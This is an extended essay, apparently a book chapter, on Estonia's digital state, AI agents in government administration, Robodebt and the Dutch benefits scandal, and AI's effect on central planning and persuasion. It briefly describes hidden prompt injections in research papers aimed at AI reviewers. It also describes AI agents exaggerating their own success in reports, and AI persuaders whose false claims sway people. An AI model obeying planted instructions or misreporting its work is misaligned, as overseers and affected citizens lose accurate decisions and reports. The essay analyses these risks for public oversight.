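Estonia probably benefited from its small population of 1.3 million, from having few old computer systems to protect when it became independent in 1991, and from having Russia as a neighbour, which gives Estonians a reason to take digital security seriously. People who doubt that other countries can copy Estonia often cite these circumstances. But Latvia and Lithuania are also small, left the Soviet Union in the same year and have the same neighbour, so these circumstances can't explain why Estonia moved so much earlier. Lithuania did not issue electronic identity cards until 2009, and Latvia waited until 2012.

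Unlike Estonia, Finland had no fresh start, and it has four times as many people. It launched its own data exchange layer on X-Road software in 2015 and later required most state agencies to use it. The software works there, but it seems to matter less than in Estonia because Finnish agencies already had working links between many of their databases. Ukraine's exchange system, Trembita, uses technology descended from X-Road in a far larger country and has kept running during a full-scale war, so a small population doesn't seem to be a requirement either.

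Finland issued an electronic identity card in 1999, three years before Estonia, but made it voluntary, and most Finns went on logging in with their bank passwords. Germany put a similar chip in its identity cards from 2010, and for years most holders never used it. The technology was much the same in all three countries, but Estonia made the card compulsory and its banks steered customers towards it.

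The Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit foundation, credits cross-party support, European Union money and close cooperation with private firms. Political agreement clearly mattered, but it was easy to reach, because no party loses much when the tax office shares a record with the benefits office. Internet voting, where parties think they have something to lose, has been far more divisive.

Trust is the hardest explanation to test, because people who trust the state may use its services more, but people who have used a service for years without trouble may also come to trust the state. The bank statements affair suggests that Estonians' trust has depended partly on someone catching abuses. e-Governance Academy's *Why did Estonia succeed with its digital transformation*, which gives the view of people who built the system, concedes that the success is to a great extent "a story of luck and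 timing". The academy had reason to play down luck, since it advises other governments on copying Estonia.

On this evidence, Estonia's digital state has lasted mainly because the law requires people to carry the card and agencies to reuse data, while each agency stays in charge of its own records. Having a small population and starting from scratch also made the system cheaper. None of this guarantees further progress, and Resolution Foundation's *Estonia’s radical transformation* (2024) says the country's digital agenda has lost momentum.

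### How much time does it save?

Estonian officials and admirers have often said that X-Road saves the country more than 1,400 years of working time annually. The usual calculation assumes that 5 per cent of queries replace a task a person would have done, and that each of these saves 15 minutes. With a billion queries a year, that gives

1,000,000,000 × 5% × 15 minutes = 12.5 million hours ≈ 1,430 years

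The result counts years of 24-hour days, so it understates the number of working years. But the two assumptions matter much more. Neither is based on observing people at work, and the 5 per cent share stays fixed even as computers generate more of the traffic. At the rate of July 2026, X-Road carries about 4.5 billion queries a year. The same formula then gives 56 million hours, or two working weeks for every worker in Estonia, which is hard to believe. If an agency's computer checked an address every day instead of once a week, the claimed saving from those checks would rise sevenfold, even if the extra checks saved no time.

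Another popular claim is that digital signatures save 2 per cent of national income. The figure appears to be based on each worker saving five of about 250 working days a year. Ilves puts the number of signatures at more than 100 million a year. Each would have to save about 17 minutes on average for some 700,000 workers to save 40 hours each. That is plausible if the alternative is a trip across town to sign a contract, but not if it is an emailed confirmation. The savings are surely real, but a trustworthy estimate would require comparing offices that use digital signatures with offices that do the same work another way.

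### Which causes of failure did Estonia avoid?

| Cause | Estonia's experience |
|---|---|
| Distorted information | Hardly faced. X-Road would deliver a false income as faithfully as a true one, but nobody's career depends on the figures it carries |
| Fixation on metrics | Not faced. The system sets no targets |
| Missing tacit knowledge | Not faced. It moves facts that someone has already written down |
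| Lack of consent | Partly avoided. People can see some uses of their data, but mostly can't refuse them |
| Resistance by officials and elites | Largely avoided by design, since agencies keep their databases and decide who may query them |
| Change of regime | Tested only by ordinary elections |

Estonia's main achievement is therefore to have got agencies to share data despite their fear of doing so, which has held up many projects. It succeeded by asking for much less than Glushkov did. If Soviet ministries had all joined something like X-Road in 1970, planners could have looked up a factory's reported steel stocks in seconds. They would still have had to find out whether the report was true and decide where the steel should go.

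### Identity codes for AI agents

Estonia now wants to extend the system to AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself, such as filing a tax return. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a plan to give these agents digital identities. *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Aldane, 2026) describes the aim as tracking the decisions that AI systems make. The identities would also limit what an agent can do. At present people often have to give an AI assistant full access to their accounts and files (The News International, *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities*, 2026).

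Ilves, who stresses that he is giving a personal view, says Estonia plans something much more modest than the legal rights for bots that some newspapers reported were coming. Estonians already delegate tasks to each other through official systems. For example, an accountant files a client's taxes under her own identity, with permissions the client has granted and can limit. The tax board can see that she isn't the client, what she may do and when her authority ends. If the client gives the same job to an AI agent, the tax board sees only the client.

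In the design Ilves describes, Mari would get a second code, perhaps beginning with 9, in a separate register that links it to her. She would attach permissions to that code and let her software agent act under it. The agent might be allowed to prepare her tax return but not submit it. If it made a mistake, the record would show that software had acted for Mari and what it had been permitted to do.

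That would show who was responsible better than it would explain what went wrong. Ilves expects one person to run dozens of agents, in many versions, under a single code. Unless somebody also records which agent acted and what instructions it had, the records would identify only Mari. A permission also can't show whether the agent used it sensibly, just as the Financial Intelligence Unit's signature couldn't show whether its queries were lawful.

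By October the government had narrowed the plan. Companies would have to wait, and each individual could register only one agent while officials assessed how the system worked. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that experts still thought the scheme could create security risks and miss its goals. The narrower plan at least resembles X-Road, which also began as a small trial, with three databases.

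## Which old failures return when AI administers?

Estonia plans to start with one AI agent per person. Other governments have announced far larger plans but have so far published little evidence of what their systems do. The clearest warnings come from two older automated systems, in Australia and the Netherlands.

### Announcements and results

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". In May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office. It also plans to train 80,000 federal employees. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform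 50% of Government Operations* (2026) describes an August workshop for more than 100 officials, and Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that 17 technology partners joined in November. The government does not seem to have published how much work the agents do or how often they make mistakes.

The Emirati plan itself sets a 50 per cent target, and the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI. Suppose a ministry has ten services, and the five least used account for 2 per cent of its cases. If the government counts services rather than cases, the ministry can meet the target by converting those five to AI, while people still handle 98 per cent of cases. A minister who reports that an AI agent works badly and should be withdrawn also risks a worse assessment.

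Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted a chatbot called Diella to minister in September 2025 and promised tenders completely free of corruption. The president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, Tirana Times reports. The government now describes a more modest role. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* says that decision-making "will remain human" and that work on the new electronic procurement system is about to start. Diella is supposed to gather each bidder's details from more than 40 public registers and help oversee the drafting and evaluation of tenders. Fetching records would save companies a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't require making software a minister, since X-Road already does something similar.

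Prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The accusations remain unproven, and the suspect tenders don't include Diella's own development. But the people who choose an AI system's rules and data can still take bribes.

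On 29 September 2026, the United States launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions using information from some 29,000 official websites. It can only provide information for now (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*), but the government promises forms and renewals by early 2027 (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). President Trump has ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with it (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*).

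At launch, the chatbot contradicted Trump by stating that Joe Biden won the 2020 election. Scribner notes that it later began declining some political questions. A government service may have a good reason to avoid politics, but the change also shows how quickly the operator of a single website can alter what all its users are told. Changing the same information across thousands of separate sites would take longer and involve more people who might object.

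In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, for three months, and users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial, it found no robust evidence that such savings made the department more productive. Today's systems are much more capable, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can now do, but they help show how far self-reported savings can differ from measured output.

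### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt used tax records to look for overpayments, but these records often gave only a yearly total. If the person did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a man is unemployed for the first half of the year and receives 600 dollars a fortnight in benefits. He then finds a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight and stops claiming. Under a simplified version of the rules, a claimant can earn 100 dollars a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

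| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit he received | $600 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $150 | No claim |

He has received exactly what he was entitled to. But the system treats him as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight when he was out of work, so it calculates

false debt = 13 × ($600 − $150) = $5,850

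A 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to 6,435 dollars. The error would disappear if the employer reported the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to name the financial year.

Such cases were common because few claimants had steady incomes. The Conversation cites government data showing that the share of claimants with a stable income over a year ranged from under 3 per cent to 10 per cent, depending on the benefit. Most of the others had fortnights when their income differed from their average by more than 200 dollars.

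The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but previously a discrepancy only prompted an official to check the file, contact the claimant and, if necessary, ask the employer. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. In September 2016 the automated system began sending 20,000 notices a week, and claimants had to disprove the debts themselves. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

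These details come from the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, quoted at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The commission also found that officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

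Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet avoided the problem by omitting averaging and falsely stating that the method of calculating payments would not change. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, but ministers defended the scheme for nearly three more years.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million. These figures come from Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved A$475 million in new compensation. The government had already distributed about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The package that included Robodebt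 was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. It also reports that some victims took their own lives.

Distorted information played a large part in this failure, but people introduced the worst distortion, in the cabinet papers. The scheme also removed the officials who knew from experience that a discrepancy often had an innocent explanation. In Ashby's terms, it replaced staff who could respond in many ways with a system that had very few responses.

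### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and later checked whether they had paid their own share of the cost. For years it treated even a small unproven amount as grounds for reclaiming the whole benefit. Suppose childcare cost 10,000 euros, the state covered 90 per cent, and a mother could prove she had paid only 900 of her 1,000 euros. The authority could reclaim the full 9,000 euros. Under a proportional rule, it would have recognised 9,900 euros of costs, reduced her benefit to 8,910 euros and reclaimed 90 euros.

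In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called this "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of the law until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021, when the number of affected parents was usually estimated at 26,000. By 2025, more than 40,000 had been officially recognised as victims. Each was entitled to at least 30,000 euros, a total of more than 1.2 billion euros.

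The tax authority also used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to choose applications for closer checks. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled this discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores, so they could hardly tell whether a score was justified.

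But the model caused only part of the scandal. Human investigators had also targeted entire childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised one such case in Eindhoven, which affected more than 200 families. Even if the tax authority had chosen every case by hand, officials and judges would still have read the law in a way that turned a missing 100 euros into a debt of 9,000.

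Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and the Dutch model sorted applications by risk, so neither system resembled current AI. A modern AI agent could read a payslip, notice that a job began in January and ask the claimant about it. It would probably have avoided many of Robodebt's errors, but only if officials had allowed it to treat averaging as unreliable. An agent would also enforce a disproportionate rule more efficiently, such as one that reclaims 9,000 euros because 100 are missing.

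### Writing for the machine

People who know that software will judge them can adapt to it, just as hospital managers adapted to ministers' targets. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this in Kenya in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They gave more than 1,500 people an app that recorded their smartphone use, and offered to pay them if an algorithm classified them in a certain way. Participants changed their behaviour to earn the money. When people knew how the decision rule worked, a rule designed to account for such changes worked better than a standard one.

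When an AI reads the documents, an applicant may only have to change the wording to get a better result. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found that 17 research papers contained instructions telling AI reviewers to give favourable assessments, hidden in white or tiny text that a person would overlook. A company bidding for a government contract could try the same trick, or simply test 500 versions of its bid on a similar model and submit the one with the highest score. The second method requires no false statements, so an honest auditor might find nothing wrong. This is Goodhart's law again, but it works faster because the bidder can learn from 500 trials in an afternoon instead of one tender a year.

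An AI agent that reports on its own work may also exaggerate its success, as Soviet directors did to protect their careers. The agent has no career, but its training may have rewarded reports that looked successful. A ministry that relied on the agent's own account could therefore be misled, and would need someone else to compare a sample of the agent's decisions with the facts.

Choosing the wrong measure can do harm even if nobody games it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) found that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not record race. Much of the gap among low-income workers claiming a tax credit came from a decision to look for wrongly claimed credits. Selecting the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black claimants. An AI auditor could pursue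 either goal very well, but somebody still has to choose between them.

### Who checks the decision?

A government can have several AI agents check each other's decisions to catch errors. Suppose one agent misses 10 per cent of wrong decisions. If a second also misses 10 per cent, independently of the first, only 1 per cent get past both. But if both agents run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors, the share that gets past both could stay close to 10 per cent.

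Agents might also check work less carefully in a group than alone, if each relies on the others to catch mistakes. Public administrators know this problem from committees, and they usually address it by making one member answerable for the result. That might work for agents too.

The usual promise that a human will make the final decision is only as good as the time the human has to make it. An official who approves 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If 2 per cent are wrong, the official sees eight wrong decisions a day among 392 good ones, and is strongly tempted to approve them all without checking.

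*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, so the experiments do not show that officials blindly obey computers. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the benefits scandal had just made them more careful. Automation may still cause more trouble in a busy office than these results suggest, because participants in an experiment do not have a heavy caseload.

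### Do people accept decisions by algorithm?

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to judge EU decision-making by politicians alone, by AI alone, and by politicians and AI together. Respondents thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference in the quality of the process or the results between politicians alone and politicians with AI. They tended to consider decision-making by AI alone illegitimate.

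People may accept an algorithm in return for surprisingly little control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model's forecasts. About a third chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them, even if only by a few points. This is mildly encouraging for a government that lets people correct its decisions, but it also suggests that a nearly meaningless right of correction could win acceptance for a bad system. The result may not apply to benefits claimants, who are subject to an algorithm's decisions rather than using it themselves as the participants did.

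Both experiments measured reactions to imagined policies or low-stakes tasks, so they can't show how people would feel after an AI agent stopped their rent money, or paid them in an hour when an official would have taken six weeks.

A court can require more of a government system than public acceptance. The Dutch system SyRI linked government records on work, taxes, benefits, housing and other matters, and used a risk model to find people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in a few mostly poor neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

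The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but they objected that nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI worked. The state would not disclose the risk model, and it did not automatically tell people that the model had flagged them. The court therefore couldn't check whether the model discriminated against poor people or migrants, and it held that the law's safeguards were too weak for such a large intrusion. The same objection could apply to an AI agent whose developer keeps its workings secret. Even full disclosure of a large neural network might not satisfy the judges, because a citizen can't work out from billions of numbers why the agent refused a claim.

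### Human officials make mistakes too

A fair comparison has to include decisions people make without AI. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one immigration judge and 88 per cent before another in the same court. The judges might have seen somewhat different cases, but hardly different enough to explain that gap. A single AI system would at least treat identical applications more consistently.

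Algorithms can also predict better than officials. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York, where judges must estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. They trained a model on past cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. The model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people with no more failures to appear, while also reducing racial disparities in either case. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them, so the researchers relied partly on comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who had released more people of similar apparent risk.

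Those gains were simulated, and results in actual use have been less impressive. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Amsterdam spent years developing a model to select welfare applications for investigation and took unusual care to remove bias. In a live trial in 2023, the model did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look, and it showed new biases, according to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*. The city then dropped the model.

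A low average error rate can also hide a difference in how errors spread. Suppose 100 officials decide 2,000 cases each, and each official has a 5 per cent chance of misinterpreting a new rule. On average, five officials get it wrong, affecting 10,000 cases. If one AI system decides all 200,000 cases with the same 5 per cent chance of error, the average is again 10,000, but the system gets either every case right or every case wrong. A uniform mistake should be easier to notice, and one correction can fix it everywhere. But the government took years to act on Robodebt's mistake, even though it was very easy to notice.

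### What Cybersyn suggests

In 2013 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed "algorithmic regulation", in which governments would set a goal, measure results as they happen and let algorithms adjust the rules. This is the feedback loop again, with software making the corrections. Medina drew lessons for such systems from Chile in two 2015 articles, *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* and *The Cybersyn Revolution*. She argues that the state can push for technology that benefits ordinary people, that limits on data collection help prevent abuse, and that a new system achieves little unless the organisations around it also change.

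Robodebt offers uncomfortable support for her last point. The department did change its organisation to suit the technology, but by removing the staff who used to investigate discrepancies. Cybersyn's engineers had explicit instructions to involve workers and often failed to do so. Promises of human oversight in a plan for AI agents may likewise fail unless someone checks whether the humans have the time, information and authority to overrule the software.

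Beer's design for Cybersyn gave a factory a fixed time to fix a fault before anyone above it was alerted. A benefits office could similarly give claimants time to correct a record, with a person to help them, before it raised a debt. Robodebt formally gave people a chance to respond, but it treated silence as grounds for a debt, even when the letter had gone to an old address.

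## Which old limits could AI remove?

Robodebt could send 20,000 notices a week only because it skipped the investigation that officials used to carry out. An AI agent might make that shortcut unnecessary by reading the payslips, writing to the employer and questioning the claimant, however many cases there were. AI could also ease several other old problems, but it could help rulers get around people who used to be able to stop them.

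### Treating each case separately

Governments use crude categories largely because skilled staff are scarce. If a proper investigation takes an official three hours, a million investigations would take about 1,800 people a year. If an AI agent could do the same work for 5 dollars a file, a million files would cost 5 million dollars, or about 0.3 per cent of what Australia unlawfully demanded through Robodebt.

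Agents are improving quickly, though from a low base. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent. Checking a payslip is much easier than designing a building, so a low score on this test doesn't rule out good casework. A benefits office would have to run its own test on old files whose correct outcome it already knows.

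Some bottlenecks would remain even with better investigation. By the law of requisite variety, an office that learns more about its cases gains little unless it can also respond in more ways. If the statute allows only a full benefit or none, an agent that assesses a claimant's situation perfectly still has to pick one of the two. Appeals could also pile up. If 3 per cent of a million claimants appeal and the tribunal hears 10,000 cases a year, one year's appeals take three years to clear. Claimants will have AI agents too, so appealing could take almost no money or effort.

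Some crude categories are worth keeping. A fixed pension age doesn't account for differences in people's health, but anyone can check whether they qualify, and an official can't make an exception for a friend. An AI assessment of each person's fitness to work might be fairer on average but would be much harder to challenge.

### Relying less on one number

An English hospital met its target for new eye appointments while follow-up patients lost their sight. The evidence was in its staff's incident forms, but ministry officials could not read every form from every hospital, so they relied on the target. AI could read all the forms, along with complaints and doctors' notes, and report that one clinic kept harming patients in the same way. It could find problems that nobody had thought to measure, which usually takes an inspector's visit.

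But an AI system can misunderstand what it reads. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has been testing models on its own everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A ministry's AI could similarly mistake badly completed forms for evidence of bad treatment.

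Staff would also write differently once they knew that AI was reading. If incident forms lowered a hospital's rating, nurses would come under pressure to file fewer. *AI Can’t Replace Free Markets*, published by the pro-market project Human Progress, similarly argues that data for economic planning become unreliable when people change their behaviour to escape the system. A ministry could reduce the pressure by using the forms only to decide where to send inspectors. Ministers would probably still publish a single score, because voters can understand a ranking without reading ten million forms.

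### Auditing everyone

AI can also make audits cheap. Suppose a hospital manager gains 10 by falsifying a figure and loses 200 if an auditor discovers it. Then

expected gain from cheating = 10 − 200 × chance of getting caught

The expected gain from cheating is zero when the chance of being caught is 5 per cent. If an audit always uncovers cheating, then cheating is profitable on average when a ministry audits 4 per cent of managers and unprofitable when it audits 6 per cent. With AI, the ministry could afford to audit every manager.

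But auditing everyone still fails if the auditor sees only the cheat's own records. If staff enter a five-hour wait as just under four hours in every file, the files match and the auditor will find almost no sign of the false entry.

| Managers audited | What the auditor sees | Chance an audit uncovers cheating | Chance of getting caught | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Everything | 100% | 4% | +2 |
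| 6% | Everything | 100% | 6% | −2 |
| 100% | The hospital's own records | 2% | 2% | +6 |
| 10% | Ambulance logs and patients' accounts as well | 80% | 8% | −6 |

The percentages in the third and fourth columns are made up, but any similar figures would lead to the same conclusion. Checking one manager in ten against other people's records can deter cheating better than checking every manager against their own records. AI may therefore be most useful in auditing for comparing records that different people keep. Agencies would have to share those records and the law would have to allow it, and both of these are older problems.

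Mass auditing can also produce many false accusations. Suppose 1 per cent of a million records are false, and an AI auditor catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 9,000 false records and 9,900 honest ones, so just over half of the flagged records are honest. Somebody has to investigate each one before demanding money or dismissing anyone.

### Does AI solve the knowledge problem?

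Hayek argued that decisions should stay with the person on the spot, because much of what that person knows can't be sent to the centre. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI will make much of this knowledge transferable, which will favour central control.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two branches of a café chain. Either the headquarters or the managers can own the branches' equipment. Owners can keep using the equipment if the partnership breaks down, so they have more reason to put in effort, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

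The model depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both branches. The second, α, is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that people divide the proceeds according to what each adds, on average, to every possible team. The parts of a manager's incentive that depend on ownership are then

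central ownership: λ/6

local ownership: 1/6 + α/2

Central ownership gives the stronger incentive if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), central ownership is better whenever coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It can be better below that point too, because it also gives headquarters more reason to invest.

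The result reverses if the manager's knowledge can't be transferred. Local ownership is then always better, as Hayek would have expected, because headquarters can't make good use of the equipment without the manager. AI could change this by extracting skills from recordings and transcripts, or by finding patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper would notice.

AI also lets headquarters deal with more branches at once. In a version of the model with 100 branches and the same α, central ownership is sure to win once λ exceeds about 12 if headquarters can handle only 10 of them. That threshold falls to about 1.2 if headquarters can handle all 100.

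Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from business. In the 1980s, software at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to offer free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Computers helped to centralise decisions in retail, but most of that centralisation came before today's AI. Citizens also can't switch to another tax office when theirs makes a mistake, whereas a retail chain's customers can shop elsewhere.

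The model also leaves out the arrangement that worked in Estonia, where agencies query each other's databases directly, because it assumes that local managers can't cooperate without headquarters. If AI makes direct links easier, it could improve coordination without giving the centre more power.

Goldfarb's published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while many branch decisions already follow a manual. AI could give an independent café owner the head office's skills and make the chain less necessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they expect centralisation to prevail where decisions strongly affect each other. In a health service, both could be right. A rural clinic with expert AI advice might need the ministry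 less on an ordinary day, but an epidemic would still call for central control of ventilators.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* returns to Hayek's point that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People wanted one partly because they had seen it, so no database from 1978 could have revealed the demand. The essay adds that training data always reflect somebody's choice about what to record. A bank might keep the transcript of a meeting with a borrower but not the pauses that made the manager suspicious.

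The AI company Thinking Machines agrees that gathering knowledge for a "centralized intelligence" runs into the same difficulty as central planning, according to a quotation on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2026).

The argument about discovery is stronger than the one about unrecorded detail, since AI can learn from video and sound as well as transcripts. The Cosmos essay concedes that self-driving cars have acquired a skill that Polanyi thought theory could never replace. But the argument about discovery still leaves room for more centralisation. One reader replied on the Cosmos Institute site that a fully planned economy may be impossible but a dramatically more centralised one is possible. That seems right, because a government could take over the ordering of hospital supplies without having to predict new inventions like the Walkman.

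Tests on professional work give some idea of how much tacit knowledge AI has already acquired. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round, Hong and colleagues found that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. The researchers showed Claude Fable 5.1 many graphics in Epoch's style and asked for a new one. Its chart was cluttered, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. The examples hadn't conveyed the designer's tacit knowledge of what to leave out. But the researchers had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because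 the same model usually did it acceptably on the first try.

These few tasks came from one organisation, whose staff also graded them. A model may also fail because it lacks background information that somebody could easily have supplied. The results still suggest that a government that dismissed its experienced staff today would lose knowledge AI doesn't yet have. They are much weaker evidence about 2030, given how quickly AI is improving.

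### Old software and stubborn agencies

Many government databases run on old programs that few people understand. AI can rebuild such a program when it can check the results against the original. Engineers could run a million past pension cases through both versions and let AI agents correct the new one where the two disagree. If 300 cases still differed, people could examine those by hand.

This method copies the old program's mistakes, so a perfect reconstruction of Robodebt would still average people's incomes. It also works only where there is an original to compare with. The FBI's Virtual Case File failed largely because nobody had settled what the new system should do, which can't be determined from past results.

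Cheap software would prevent some vetoes. If ten agencies must all approve a shared system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the system has a 35 per cent chance of approval. Suppose half of the refusals would come from agencies that can't afford to replace their old software. If AI made replacement affordable for them, each agency's chance of agreeing would rise to 95 per cent and the system's chance of approval to 60 per cent.

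The remaining refusals come from agencies that don't want others to see their figures. The Soviet finance minister opposed Glushkov's plan for reasons other than old software, and a cheaper connection might even have alarmed him more. AI could still make such disputes more honest, because an agency could no longer claim that connecting its database would take ten years.

### Agreement or persuasion?

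AI might also help a government find out what people would accept before it acts. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. In small groups, each member wrote an opinion on a political question, and the AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept. The members ranked the statements and criticised the top-ranked one, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

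AI could lead thousands of discussions at once, while a human mediator can lead only one. Through such discussions in 1982, West Germany's government might have learned that people objected mainly to the use of census answers to correct population registers, and might have dropped that plan before anyone organised a boycott. But participants can widely approve a statement because it is vague. People who didn't take part haven't agreed to anything, and the government still chooses the question to be discussed.

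Governments can also use the same technology to win people over to a decision they have already made. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, several of them world champions, moved opinions by about 8 points, even though they had chosen the topics, had paid research time and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average.

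The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect a persuader who made more false claims.

AI also increased donations when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who'd had a neutral chat, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

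When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading might offer little protection in a referendum, because a government needs a majority on only one day. It matters more for a census or a health database, which depends on people's cooperation for years. A government that wanted real consent could ask people again after several months, once they had heard the other side, and treat only the later answer as agreement.

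The participants were survey volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, but many people would close a ministry's chat window much sooner. Opponents could also use persuasive AI. The danger is greatest where the government's chatbot is the only one people have to use, for instance to claim a benefit.

### When officials can no longer refuse

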